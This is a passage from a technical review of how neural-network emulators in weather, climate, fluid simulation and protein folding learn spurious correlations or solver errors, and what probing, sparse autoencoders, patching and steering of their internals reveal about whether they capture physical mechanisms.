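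Much of this pattern comes from how these networks learn. Outside the tropics, almost every training example shows the balance between wind and pressure at scales the networks can represent, and a forecast that broke this balance would usually have a large error. Training often discourages fine detail. A model that predicts a sharp front in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, for the missing front and for the false one, so a blurred forecast often scores better. The early growth of a tiny error depends on motions that are largely missing from the data, and a network can make good forecasts for a week without learning it. Very strong cyclones do appear in the data, but too rarely to affect the average error much.

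One model name can also refer to several different networks. Hakim and Masanam used the 1-, 3- and 6-hour versions of Pangu-Weather to show how wind adjusts to pressure, but the version with the best ten-day forecasts takes 24-hour steps. The whole adjustment happens within one of those steps, so that network has to learn only the result.

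## Correlations and numerical errors learned from climate and physics simulations

Next week's weather will mostly resemble weather in a model's training data, but climate researchers often ask about conditions that have never occurred, such as a much warmer ocean with no extra carbon dioxide (CO₂). A network that has learned only which conditions usually occur together can make poor predictions for such conditions. It may also have learned the numerical errors of the program that generated its training data.

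### Carbon dioxide as a stand-in for ocean temperature

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps and can simulate decades. It does not predict the ocean. At every step, the user supplies the sea surface temperature, sea ice and incoming sunlight, and in many versions the CO₂ concentration.

Ocean temperature and CO₂ affect the atmosphere differently. Air temperature near the surface largely follows sea temperature, and winds carry the ocean's warmth and moisture over land. Extra CO₂ cools the stratosphere within weeks, but most of the surface warming it causes comes later, as the ocean heats up. In ACE's training data, warm oceans and high CO₂ occurred together, so the network could attribute the effects of one to the other.

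Two earlier versions learned from SHiELD, a physics-based model from the US agency NOAA. ACE2-SHiELD was trained on simulations of the years 1940 to 2020. ACE2-SOM was trained on simulations in which a simplified ocean had fully adjusted to one, two or four times the 1997 CO₂ level. Both did well as long as ocean temperature and CO₂ kept their usual relationship. ACE2-SHiELD reproduced the climate of past periods outside its training data. ACE2-SOM accurately predicted the climate at three times the 1997 level, and did reasonably well when CO₂ rose by 2% a year for 70 years.

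Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, describe three tests that revealed the errors by separating these two inputs. When the ocean was 4°C warmer but CO₂ stayed at historical levels, ACE2-SHiELD predicted that the air over the sea would warm only slightly and the land would cool. When the ocean warmed as observed but CO₂ stayed at its 1979 level, the simulated global air temperature rose by only about 0.3°C from 1980 to 2020, which is too little. When CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, the atmosphere in ACE2-SOM jumped almost at once to a state it should have reached only after the ocean had warmed.

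### Nine simulations with independent CO₂

Clark and colleagues repaired the problem by changing the training data. They ran SHiELD nine more times, for five years each, while the whole ocean warmed steadily by 1°C a year. Every 30 days, they set CO₂ to a new random level:

X(t) = 2ⁿ⁽ᵗ⁾ X₀

Here n(t) is a random number between −2 and 2, so CO₂ ranged from a quarter of the central value X₀ to four times X₀. Three runs used the 1997 level as X₀, three used twice that level, and three used four times that level. The researchers chose powers of two because each doubling of CO₂ has roughly the same effect on the planet's energy balance. The 30-day intervals gave the stratosphere time to adjust to each new level.

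Clark and colleagues then trained eight networks on 90 simulated years each, four with these "random-CO₂" data and four without. The first four used 30 years each of historical simulations, fully adjusted climates and random-CO₂ simulations. The other four used 45 years each of the first two kinds. In each group, two networks had a rule that enforced energy conservation and two did not, and each pair was trained from two different random starting points. The table compares the results with those of the earlier version that had failed each test.

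| Test | Earlier ACE | New ACE without random-CO₂ data | New ACE with random-CO₂ data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean 4°C warmer, historical CO₂ | Land cools | Somewhat better, still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22°C |
| Observed ocean warming, CO₂ fixed at 1979 level | Air near the surface warms too little | Reasonable near the surface, stratosphere too cold | Accurate |
| CO₂ suddenly quadrupled | Stratosphere adjusts in under 15 days instead of about 60 | Slower, but still too fast | Matches SHiELD |

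The new networks also had a different design from the earlier ones, so the last two columns give the most informative comparison. They show that the random-CO₂ data caused most of the improvement. The new network also needed less training data than either of the earlier versions, which used about 132 and 120 simulated years.

Enforcing energy conservation helped much less. The rule requires that

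change in the atmosphere's energy per second = net energy entering it + 1.13 W/m²

and adds the same small temperature correction everywhere to make the two sides equal. The 1.13 watts per square metre are there because SHiELD's own energy budget does not balance, and the emulator has to reproduce that error too. Without the random-CO₂ data, the rule slowed the response to quadrupled CO₂, but not enough. With those data, the network roughly conserved energy even without the rule.

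The first two tests are less demanding for the new network than they may seem, because its training data included oceans up to 5°C warmer than normal at many levels of CO₂. A 4°C warming with historical CO₂ lies within that range. A ten-year simulation after CO₂ quadrupled is a better test of generalisation, because a simple ocean responded to the energy flows that the network predicted, and none of the networks had trained with a responding ocean. The network trained without random-CO₂ data had not reached the right climate after ten years. The one trained with those data followed SHiELD to the new climate and also reproduced the drop in reflected sunlight caused by a loss of cloud, although ACE has no variable for clouds.

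It was unreliable in one of four 1,000-year simulations. Stratospheric water dropped to almost nothing in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6°C in about eight years. The cause is unknown, but the comparisons suggest it was mainly something other than the random-CO₂ data or the energy rule.

### Warming the ocean one patch at a time

Even without any change in CO₂, an emulator can confuse the effects of different parts of the ocean, because their temperatures also tend to change together. The contrast between the eastern and western Pacific that Falasca's emulator reproduced comes mostly from low clouds. Warming the western tropical Pacific heats the upper air over the eastern Pacific, which makes the air there more stable. More low cloud then forms and reflects more sunlight back to space. Warming the eastern Pacific itself reduces the low cloud.

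Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, tested whether ACE had learned this. They divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches, then warmed and cooled each one separately by up to 2°C. Each simulation ran for 12 years, which made 2,616 simulated years for each version of ACE. The result is a map of how strongly the planet's net radiation responds to each part of the ocean. Physicists call this kind of map a Green's function. If the effects simply add up, it also gives the response to any other pattern of ocean temperatures:

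R(t) ≈ Σₚ (ΔRₚ / Aₚ) Tₚ(t)

Here ΔRₚ is the change in the planet's net radiation when patch p warms by Aₚ at its centre, and Tₚ(t) is how much warmer than average the centre was at time t.

ACE2-ERA5, a version trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, produced a map much like the average of five physics-based models, though with weaker local effects. ACE-EAM did too, even though its training data repeated the same annual cycle of ocean temperatures for 42 years. In large parts of the tropics, that cycle varies by less than 2°C. ACE-EAM had therefore learned a relationship that held, at least roughly, outside its training range.

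The maps were less successful at reconstructing the past. The planet should have lost more energy to space as the ocean warmed, but the map from ACE2-ERA5 did not reproduce this trend. The map from a third version, ACE-FV3, was noisy and wrong in several regions. Some of its reconstructions were still comparable to those from physics-based models, possibly because its errors cancelled out.

Van Loon and colleagues could not determine how much of the missing trend came from ACE, because ERA5 itself does not have the correct trend in net radiation. The method also assumes that the effects of warming different patches add up, and the reconstruction from ACE2-ERA5 looked more realistic when the researchers used only patches warmed by 4°C. The true value is also unknown, because satellites measure the planet's response to warming only in combination with the direct effect of greenhouse gases and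 other pollutants.

Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) solved the last of these problems in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* by running the same patch experiments on an emulator and on the model that produced its training data. They trained ACE on a simulation of 1970 to 2020 by EAMv3, a physics-based model from the US Department of Energy. CO₂ was constant in this simulation, so the emulator could not use it as a stand-in for ocean temperature.

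The two maps had a correlation of 0.53, and ACE's map reproduced the expected trend in the planet's radiation. Its reconstruction varied too little from year to year, with a standard deviation of 0.32 watts per square metre compared with 0.50 in ACE's own simulation of the period. In many tropical patches, ACE and EAMv3 differed by more than noise could explain, especially in the eastern Pacific just north of the equator. The task is difficult because a patch causes large regional changes that mostly cancel out. In the three patches that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the global change was less than 0.5 watts per square metre, while ACE's regional errors reached 10.

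This is better than the result for ACE2-ERA5, but we can't tell whether the constant CO₂ was the reason, because the training data also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years of ocean temperatures contain too few different patterns to determine the effect of each patch. They would not yet replace EAMv3 with ACE for this purpose, although ACE finished the experiments in 2.3 days instead of 331.

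Other tests show that ACE has learned a good deal about how the atmosphere moves. *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) found that ACE2-ERA5 reproduces large tropical waves and the way storms interact with the jet stream. But in 37 long simulations, it never produced the reversal of tropical stratospheric winds that occurs about every 28 months. One likely reason is that such a slow change hardly affects the six-hour error that the network was trained to reduce. ACE also has only one layer for most of the stratosphere.

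### Rain predicted from its own effects

Before researchers could emulate the whole atmosphere in simulations spanning decades, they tried to replace single parts of physics-based models with neural networks. Convection was an obvious candidate. Most climate models divide the atmosphere into columns tens of kilometres wide or more, which are too wide to represent individual thunderclouds, so the models need a separate scheme to estimate how much these clouds heat, moisten or dry each column.

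Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to do this on 80 days of a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet, with a grid spacing of 4 kilometres. The network predicted heating and moistening from the temperature and humidity at each height in a column 160 kilometres wide. When they connected it to a coarse atmosphere model, it produced extremely intense storms in single grid cells, and the simulation crashed within days.

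To find the cause, they calculated how a small change in each input would affect each of the network's outputs. The most influential input was humidity at about 200 hPa, roughly 12 kilometres up. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air at that height made the network predict drying of more than 10 grams per kilogram per day at every level below. This makes no physical sense, because convection starts near the ground and grows upwards. In earlier experiments that disturbed a detailed cloud simulation, heating at each height depended mainly on the air below it.

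The network had learned a real correlation between high-altitude moisture and rain, but it used the moisture to predict rain, when in fact storms carry the moisture up. That moisture lasts only about three hours, and the training snapshots were also three hours apart, so moisture and rain almost always appeared together. This caused no problem on stored data, because the network's predictions could not affect its next input. In the coupled simulation, a little extra high-altitude moisture led the network to predict more rain and heating. The heating made the air rise faster, which carried up more moisture and further increased the predicted rain.

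Brenowitz and Bretherton removed the humidity above about 450 hPa and the temperature above about 225 hPa from the network's inputs, a remedy they called a "rather crude human intervention". The simulations then ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over ten days, their errors in temperature and humidity were about half those of the coarse model without a convection scheme. But tropical rain gradually became too weak, and the large-scale circulation that carries air up near the equator weakened by about half.

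A follow-up study, *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020), examined which of the removed inputs mattered. The researchers combined the network's responses with a simple model of atmospheric waves and looked for waves that grew without limit. Fast-moving ones were a sign that a full simulation would crash. With all inputs, the growing waves travelled at up to 50 metres per second. Removing only the upper temperatures made no difference, removing only the upper humidity raised the top speed to 100, and removing both reduced it to 1.

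The same remedy did not work for a second network, which was trained on a different kind of simulation. When the researchers removed the upper half of its temperature and humidity inputs, simulations using it still crashed after about three days. Averaging 128 predictions, each made from randomly changed inputs, worked better, but the changes had to be large, with a standard deviation of about 20%. At 15% or less, no simulation lasted more than 21 days. Brenowitz and colleagues do not recommend this averaging as a general solution, and suspect that the second network fitted its data less well. A crash alone is therefore not evidence that a network treats an effect as a cause.

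### How a network can learn a solver's errors

Training data from a physics simulation also contain the simulation's own numerical errors. Most simulations store values only at the points of a grid and estimate slopes from the differences between them. Take the function f(x) = x³, which has a slope of exactly 3 at x = 1, and a grid with a spacing of 0.1. We can estimate the slope from that point and the one before it, or from the points on either side:

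(1³ − 0.9³) / 0.1 = 2.71

(1.1³ − 0.9³) / 0.2 = 3.01

The differences from 3 are truncation errors. They arise because each formula leaves out most of an infinite series. For the first formula and a grid spacing of h, the series is

[f(x) − f(x − h)] / h = f′(x) − (h/2) f″(x) + (h²/6) f‴(x) − …

At x = 1, this gives 3 − 0.3 + 0.01 = 2.71.

Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, studied what happens when a network learns from data with such errors. They used "neural PDEs", in which researchers write down the known part of a differential equation and train a network to supply the rest. Their first example was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a moving fluid:

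∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + ν ∂²u/∂x²

The first term on the right carries the fluid along at its own speed u. The network had to learn the second term, viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed.

The simulation that produced the training data used the first slope formula, the backward one, for the known term. According to the series, this adds the term (uh/2) ∂²u/∂x² to the equation, and this term has the same form as viscosity. From the settings that Mohan and colleagues used, a grid spacing of about 0.063 and a speed of 2, we estimate this false viscosity at about 0.063, twice the true value of 0.03. The data therefore describe a fluid about three times as viscous as the one in the equation.

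Mohan and colleagues trained two neural PDEs on the same simulation, which began with a speed of 2 in half the space and 0 in the other half. One used the backward formula for its known term, as the simulation had. The other used a much more accurate formula but did worse, and its predictions contained unphysical oscillations even for the simulation it was trained on.

They then raised the starting speed in steps from 3 to 15. The model with the matching formula made steadily larger errors and put the moving front in the wrong place, but it kept the general shape of the solution. The other model's errors grew much faster, and it broke down completely at a speed of 13. The false viscosity may help explain this, because it increases with speed. At a speed of 10, it is about ten times the true viscosity, so a network that had learned the right amount for a speed of 2 would supply far too little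 at 10.

The researchers also measured how quickly small errors grow in each model, using the largest eigenvalue of its Jacobian (the matrix of responses to small changes in the input). For a model that predicts one step at a time, errors grow if this eigenvalue is above 1. In the original simulation, it stayed close to 1 for the matching model but rose well above 1 for the other. They found a similar difference for a version of the Korteweg–De Vries equation, where each model predicted 100 steps at once. The largest eigenvalue was about 20 with matching formulas and 60 with different ones, and about 25 and 100 for a wave further from the training data.

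These results are good evidence that a model can depend on having the same numerical errors as its training data, but weaker evidence that the network itself learned those errors. The backward formula also smooths out small disturbances, including any the network creates, while the more accurate formula does not. This alone could explain some of the oscillations. Comparing the network's output directly with the true viscosity term and the calculated truncation error would help separate the two explanations. Each network also learned from only one simulation, which gave it little chance to distinguish an effect that depends on speed from one that doesn't.

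Mohan and colleagues worry that the problem could be worse for large general-purpose models trained on simulations from many solvers. This is plausible, since each solver has its own errors and the people who train the model may not know about them. But Mohan and colleagues did not test this, and mixing solvers might make any single solver's errors harder to learn.

### More varied data, fewer inputs or added physics

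More varied data worked best for ACE, and the controlled comparison shows that the data were responsible. But the researchers had to know which two inputs the network was confusing, and they needed a simulator in which they could change one without the other. Researchers who train an emulator on observations of the real atmosphere can't get such data. The task also grows with each additional influence on the climate. Methane, nitrous oxide and the small particles called aerosols can all vary independently of CO₂, and the effects of aerosols differ from region to region.

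Removing an input is simpler, but it works best when the input is only an effect of what the model has to predict, like the moisture above a storm. CO₂ is a cause, and a model without it cannot predict what happens when CO₂ alone changes. The AI Model Intercomparison Project, which compares climate emulators under common rules, did not allow CO₂ as an input. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that, without CO₂, ACE2.1-ERA5 failed to learn the historical warming properly from ocean temperature and sea ice, so removing the shortcut did not make the network learn the right relationship. One difficulty is that CO₂ still affected the weather recorded in ERA5, whereas it was constant in the simulation that Wu and colleagues used.

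The network's design also matters. Clark and colleagues note that two other emulators trained on ERA5 without CO₂ responded more realistically to a warmer ocean than ACE2.1 did. Missing variables may be another problem. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which emulators warm the land too little when the ocean warms, and notes that most of these emulators do not track soil moisture.

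Constraints can rule out impossible results, but they don't identify which input caused a change. They can also move an error from one variable to another. After the sudden quadrupling of CO₂, ACE2-SOM added water vapour to the air much too quickly. A built-in rule that balanced the water budget then cut rainfall by almost 1 millimetre a day, roughly ten times the correct reduction.

Another option is to calculate the confused effect with known physics, as *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) does with ACE. A conventional radiation program calculates how extra CO₂ heats or cools the air at each height, and the researchers add the result to ACE's temperatures. They also changed the network so that its prediction for each place depends more on the immediate surroundings. Clark and colleagues report that this version gave the expected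 early changes in rainfall and evaporation. However, the radiation calculation assumes clear skies, so it leaves out the rapid changes in cloud. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in long simulations where the ocean can respond.

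## What inspection of the models' internals adds

In most of the tests so far, researchers changed a network's inputs or training data and checked its output. They can also record and alter all of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The three main ways to study activations support conclusions of different strength.

### Readable and used

Probes provide the weakest evidence. The Stanford group used them to recover forces and ellipses from its orbit models' activations, but a network may contain such information without using it.

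The invented example in which s is always three times c shows why. Suppose that a network copies its inputs into two internal units, h₁ = c and h₂ = s, and then computes

y = 3.5h₁ + 0h₂

A probe can read s perfectly from h₂, although h₂ has no effect on the output. If we deleted h₂, a probe could still compute s as 3h₁.

Probes find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into a large number of "features" without anyone specifying them in advance. It approximates a list of activations v as

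v ≈ b + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each α is the strength of that pattern. The autoencoder has to make nearly all the α values zero for any one input. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this method to GraphCast, which has 512 activations at each of about 41,000 points on its internal mesh. The paper's autoencoder had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point.

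An autoencoder helps because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cyclones and false alarms, the best single unit in GraphCast scored 0.01 as a detector of tropical cyclones, while the best autoencoder feature scored 0.48. But a feature's name only describes when it is active, so an autoencoder alone doesn't show what the network uses to make its predictions.

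Researchers can show this with causal interventions, in which they change an activation, let the network finish its calculation and compare the outputs. They can remove a feature (ablation), strengthen or weaken it (steering), or replace activations with those from another input (patching). In the invented network, changing h₂ would not change the output, which would correctly show that the network does not use h₂.

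An intervention can show that an activation matters without showing what it means. Raising h₁ makes y rise, so h₁ affects the output. Someone who had found that 3h₁ matches s might label h₁ "s" and conclude that the network uses s, but raising the input s while keeping c the same would leave the output unchanged.

### Moving a hairpin between proteins

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) probed and intervened on the structure predictors ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2). Like AlphaFold 2, each has a "trunk" of 48 blocks that update a table of positions and a table of pairs.

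The researchers wanted to know when a network settles whether part of a protein forms a helix or a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. They tested this by patching:

1. They ran the network on a "donor" protein with a hairpin and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it on a "target" protein with a helix, but replaced the activations for a stretch of 15 to 20 amino acids with the donor's. The target's own sequence stayed the same.
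3. They checked whether the predicted structure now had a hairpin in that stretch.

They also did the reverse, moving helices into hairpins. Replacing both tables in all 48 blocks transferred the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. For the protein pairs where the transfer succeeded, the researchers then replaced one table in one block at a time. In ESMFold and OpenFold, replacing the position table worked best in early blocks, and replacing the pair table worked in later ones.

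This suggests that information about the shape moves from the first table to the second. To test this, the researchers patched ESMFold's position table in the first block and cut the route between the tables. When they cut it in the early blocks, almost no hairpins formed. Cutting it only after block 12 made no difference. Boltz-1 fits the two-stage account less well. Its early stage happens almost entirely in a module before the main trunk, and pair patches worked from block 3 to block 47, which is most of the network.

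### Charge first, distance later

Lu and colleagues then looked for the information that moves between the tables. They averaged the activations for positively charged amino acids and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, which gave a "charge direction". Adding this to one helix and subtracting it from its neighbour made the network process the two as if they had opposite charges. In all three networks, this turned some of the helices into hairpins, mainly when they did it in the early blocks. In ESMFold, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved the strands about 10 ångströms further apart. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

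The researchers found a similar direction for how strongly amino acids repel water. Some helices have one water-repelling side, which usually faces the inside of the protein. Steering the two sides in opposite directions increased the exposure of the originally water-repelling side by 43 percentage points in ESMFold, 39 in OpenFold and 24 in Boltz-1.

A probe could predict the distance between two amino acids from the pair table in late blocks with an R² of about 0.9. When the researchers changed the activations to lower the predicted distance, the strands moved together and formed hairpins. The networks therefore use something closely tied to distance. However, the change was 20 times the normal spread of activations in that direction, so the result may not show how the networks normally work.

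The three networks also store this information in similar ways. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map between the pair tables of different networks, then patched translated activations into a single block of ESMFold. At best, OpenFold's activations produced the donor's shape in about 15% of cases and Boltz-1's in 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own.

These experiments give good evidence that the networks use information about charge to predict a protein's shape, but they don't show that the networks calculate electrical forces. Opposite charges often face each other across the strands of natural hairpins, and a network could learn this pattern without calculating the forces that cause it. The distance between the strands changed smoothly as the researchers increased the steering, but we would expect that whether the networks calculate forces or have only learned the pattern. Some of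 the altered structures also had overlapping atoms or broken chains.

### Naming the features in ESMFold

*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the position and pair tables at five of ESMFold's 48 blocks. A language model named 8,567 features based on where they were most active. It classed 91% of the features in the pair table as geometric, such as "strand pairing", compared with 57% in the position table.

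To check the labels, the team tested whether groups of features predicted what their labels described. Each score below is the chance that a true example ranks above a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Pair features | Predicting paired strands | Predicting contacts within a helix |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as strands or sheets | 94% | 84% |
| Labelled as helices | 74% | 99% |
| Random group of the same size | 68% | 67% |

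Each group did best on its own subject. The trunk also adds geometric information that is not easy to read from the language model feeding it. A probe on the language model's activations scored 64% at identifying which amino acids are in contact, and adding the trunk's features raised the score to 95%. The trunk added almost nothing for properties of single amino acids, such as whether one belongs to an enzyme's active site.

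Researchers can still mislabel a feature. One feature scored 95% as a detector of sites where the cell attaches sugars. It mostly detected asparagine, the amino acid these sugars attach to, so its score fell to 56% when the team compared only amino acids of the same type. When the team used this control to choose features, they found a better detector, which scored 78%.

The team also traced a "circuit" of connections between features in earlier and later blocks. It estimated each connection from how sensitive the later feature was to the earlier one, then tested it by removing the earlier feature while ESMFold ran. The table compares the resulting change in the later feature with the results of two controls. The first control was a change of the same size as the removal, and the second was a change of the same size that also pointed equally strongly towards the later feature.

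| Table | Effect relative to first control | Effect relative to second control | Cases where the connection beat the second control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 56.6 times | 1.42 times | 62% |
| Pairs | 31.7 times | 1.64 times | 88% |

The connections are real on average, but the second control shows they are much less distinctive than the first comparison suggests. They are also only links between features, whose names could be misleading.

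Liu, Fan and colleagues report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the connections. One rejected connection runs from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which form between cysteines. The support can be rather loose. For example, one supported connection links leucine to contacts between distant parts of the chain, because leucine tends to be buried and buried amino acids tend to meet. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, so the 73% would mean more if compared with the same figure for randomly paired features.

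The features were less useful for predicting the effects of mutations. The change in a protein's features after a mutation distinguished harmful mutations from harmless ones with a score of about 75%, compared with 89% for a protein language model's estimate of the mutated sequence's likelihood. The features also appeared to predict changes in stability, but performance fell to 55% when the test proteins were kept out of the training data.

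### Cyclones and heatwaves inside weather models

MacMillan and Ouellette found GraphCast features that follow tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and rain near the equator. Two features rise and fall with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The network may have inferred the ice from its effects on the weather, or the features may simply follow the seasons, as ice does. The researchers showed only a correlation. They also trained an autoencoder on GraphCast with random weights. The resulting features had daily and yearly cycles too, so such cycles alone are not evidence of learning. But the features of the trained network matched weather patterns much more closely.

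The features depend on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast from different random starting points, and compared their features with 205 cyclones. The best feature for a cyclone's position scored between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the autoencoder. In all five, several features shared the information about position, and some of these also followed the storm's pressure pattern. From the middle of the network onwards, the best feature matched the storm's position six hours ahead more closely than its current position. We would expect this if the network gradually turns the present weather into a forecast, but the study did not test whether GraphCast uses these features.

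*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) found that activations in a small version of Aurora varied mainly with the season and formed no separate cluster for storms. The model may still have information about storms, because the analysis covered only 17 stormy days and looked for the largest patterns of variation. For one European storm in 1987, the paper also identified the parts of the input that seemed most relevant. Masking the top 1% changed the forecast 3.31 times as much as masking random points.

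In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) extracted whole weather maps from the intermediate layers of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid. Each model ends with a decoder that turns activations into a forecast. The researchers trained a linear "translator" for each layer so that the decoder could also decode that layer's activations. All three models built their forecasts from coarse to fine. Large weather systems were close to geostrophic balance from the start, while smaller ones moved closer to it as the calculation went on.

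A physics-based model instead simulates the atmosphere in many short time steps. The order in the AI models may partly come from the method, because a translator trained to reduce the average error will favour the large patterns that account for most of the variation. Even so, the agreement between three quite different designs suggests the models share a way of building forecasts.

### Steering a storm

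MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature. They made a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which hit Louisiana in 2021, and changed the feature's strength at every step by an amount between −50% and +50%. The stronger the feature, the stronger the forecast hurricane. The storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land in every case except +50%, where it grew without limit.

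They then checked whether the altered storms still obeyed the balance of forces in a hurricane:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, given by how steeply the height Z of a pressure level rises with distance r from the centre. The right side gives the two outward effects on air circling at speed v, which are the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength is f. For moderate changes, the winds matched those calculated from the pressure, so GraphCast had changed wind and pressure together in the right proportion. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that this may reflect the network's ability to repair a disturbed state rather than what the feature represents.

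In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) steered two other GraphCast features, one associated with convection and the other with low-level vorticity (rotating air near the surface), during seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly. Both processes help real cyclones grow. Returning the features to their normal level for calm weather weakened the forecast storms by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Control features that are active equally often worldwide had an effect of less than 0.1 hPa, but this comparison is limited because the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection feature inside the storms, which left little to remove.

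GraphCast usually makes such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried strengthening the features. The table gives the median error in the storms' central pressure, in hPa.

| Forecast | Best setting for each storm, chosen afterwards | Setting chosen from the other six storms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature strengthened | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature strengthened | 2.5 | 2.5 |
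| Standard statistical correction | not applicable | 2.3 |

The convection feature improved the typical forecast only when the researchers already knew the answer. The vorticity feature worked much more consistently, with the same setting for every storm, but a simple pressure correction did slightly better. The reference values came from ERA5, which underestimates the depth of these storms by more than 40 hPa, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean the forecast storm is more realistic.

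One of the most important features that Gu and Last tested has no clear physical meaning. It is active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, and it stayed there when the researchers rotated the whole atmosphere around the globe. Removing it increased the global error in two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height by 19%. Removing the vorticity feature strongly affected the storms but had little effect on that global error. An explanation of GraphCast based only on its recognisable features would miss part of what makes its forecasts accurate.

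Steering also worked for a heatwave feature. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) used an autoencoder with more flexible features to find a feature for European heatwaves in SONNY, a small weather model. Strengthening it during the June 2019 heatwave raised the average forecast temperature over Europe by up to 1.42°C, and raised temperatures in parts of France and Spain by more than 3°C. It also changed the 500 hPa height, as we would expect if the feature affects the high-pressure system behind the heat. According to the abstract, steering also confirmed a typhoon feature, but the results cover only the heatwave.

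### Two readings of the evidence

Beylich and colleagues describe three views of how weather models work. The pessimistic view is that the models only interpolate between situations in their training data. The two more hopeful views are that they might implicitly solve the known equations, or that they might have found a new way to represent the physics.

The intervention studies are evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that the networks only look up past cases. A network that did this would be unlikely to have an internal setting that strengthens a storm while keeping its winds and pressure in balance. In the protein models, steering charge and distance had different effects at different stages, mostly in the direction that chemistry predicts. The networks formed these variables without being explicitly trained to do so. The optimistic interpretation is that they have learned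 parts of the mechanism and that better tools will uncover more.

These results leave room to doubt that the networks compute the governing laws. Wind and pressure are balanced in nearly every storm in the training data, so a network could learn to produce them together without representing the forces involved. Researchers also choose a few features from thousands, often because those features look familiar. None of the steering experiments checked whether the response was as large as a physical law requires under new conditions.

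A sceptic can also point to cases where the same networks respond wrongly. Boltz-1 changes a protein's fold when researchers steer its internal activations along the direction that represents charge, but it still placed ATP in a binding pocket after the charges that hold it there had been removed. GraphCast keeps a hurricane in balance when researchers steer its internal representation of the storm. But in a month-long test by Diggikar and colleagues, giving it correct temperatures made its height forecasts worse at most latitudes.

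These results are compatible, because a network can use the right variable but give it the wrong weight. One solution to the invented example was roughly y = 0.1s + 3.2c. Steering s in this model moves the prediction in the right direction but by only a tenth of the right amount, because the model relies mainly on c. Similarly, Boltz-1 may use a pocket's charge but give more weight to the pocket's resemblance to ones in its training data.

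Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could alter a binding pocket and use a probe to check whether the network's internal representation of charge changes. If it didn't, that would suggest the network did not represent the mutation's effect on charge. If it did but the predicted ligand stayed in place, they could steer the representation further to see how large a change moves the ligand.

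## Whether accurate prediction shows knowledge of the mechanism

A network can forecast a system well while giving the wrong weight to the variables that drive it. Whether such a network has learned the mechanism depends partly on what we want from a model, and engineers and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three views of what a model is for

Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, argues that the main purpose of a model is prediction in fields such as fluid mechanics and heat transfer, where engineers apply known physical laws. Conservation of energy helps explain how a hot bar cools, but in Rowan's view nothing explains the law itself, so it makes little sense to ask for a mechanism behind it.

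Rowan's own analysis, however, makes mechanism hard to do without. In the test problem, a substance spreads and reacts until it settles into a steady pattern u, given a source f:

κ∇²u + σu(1 − u²) + f = 0

The first term describes the spreading and the second the reaction. Rowan fitted four kinds of model to solutions of this equation. The first model used the right equation, with only κ and σ left to fit. The second used a few terms selected from a list that included the right ones. The third solved an equation whose terms came from a neural network, and the fourth was a network that mapped f directly to u. All four fitted the training data, but only the first two stayed accurate for sources outside the training range.

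Rowan concludes that a model can generalise in this sense only if its equations have the same form as the system's and the data determine their parameters. This is a good reason not to trust a network outside its training range without testing it, but it is too strong as a claim about what networks can ever learn. Rowan doesn't prove it, arguing only that a model of the wrong form would have to be extraordinarily lucky to generalise. The climate emulator ACE-EAM gave roughly the right response to ocean temperatures beyond those in its training data.

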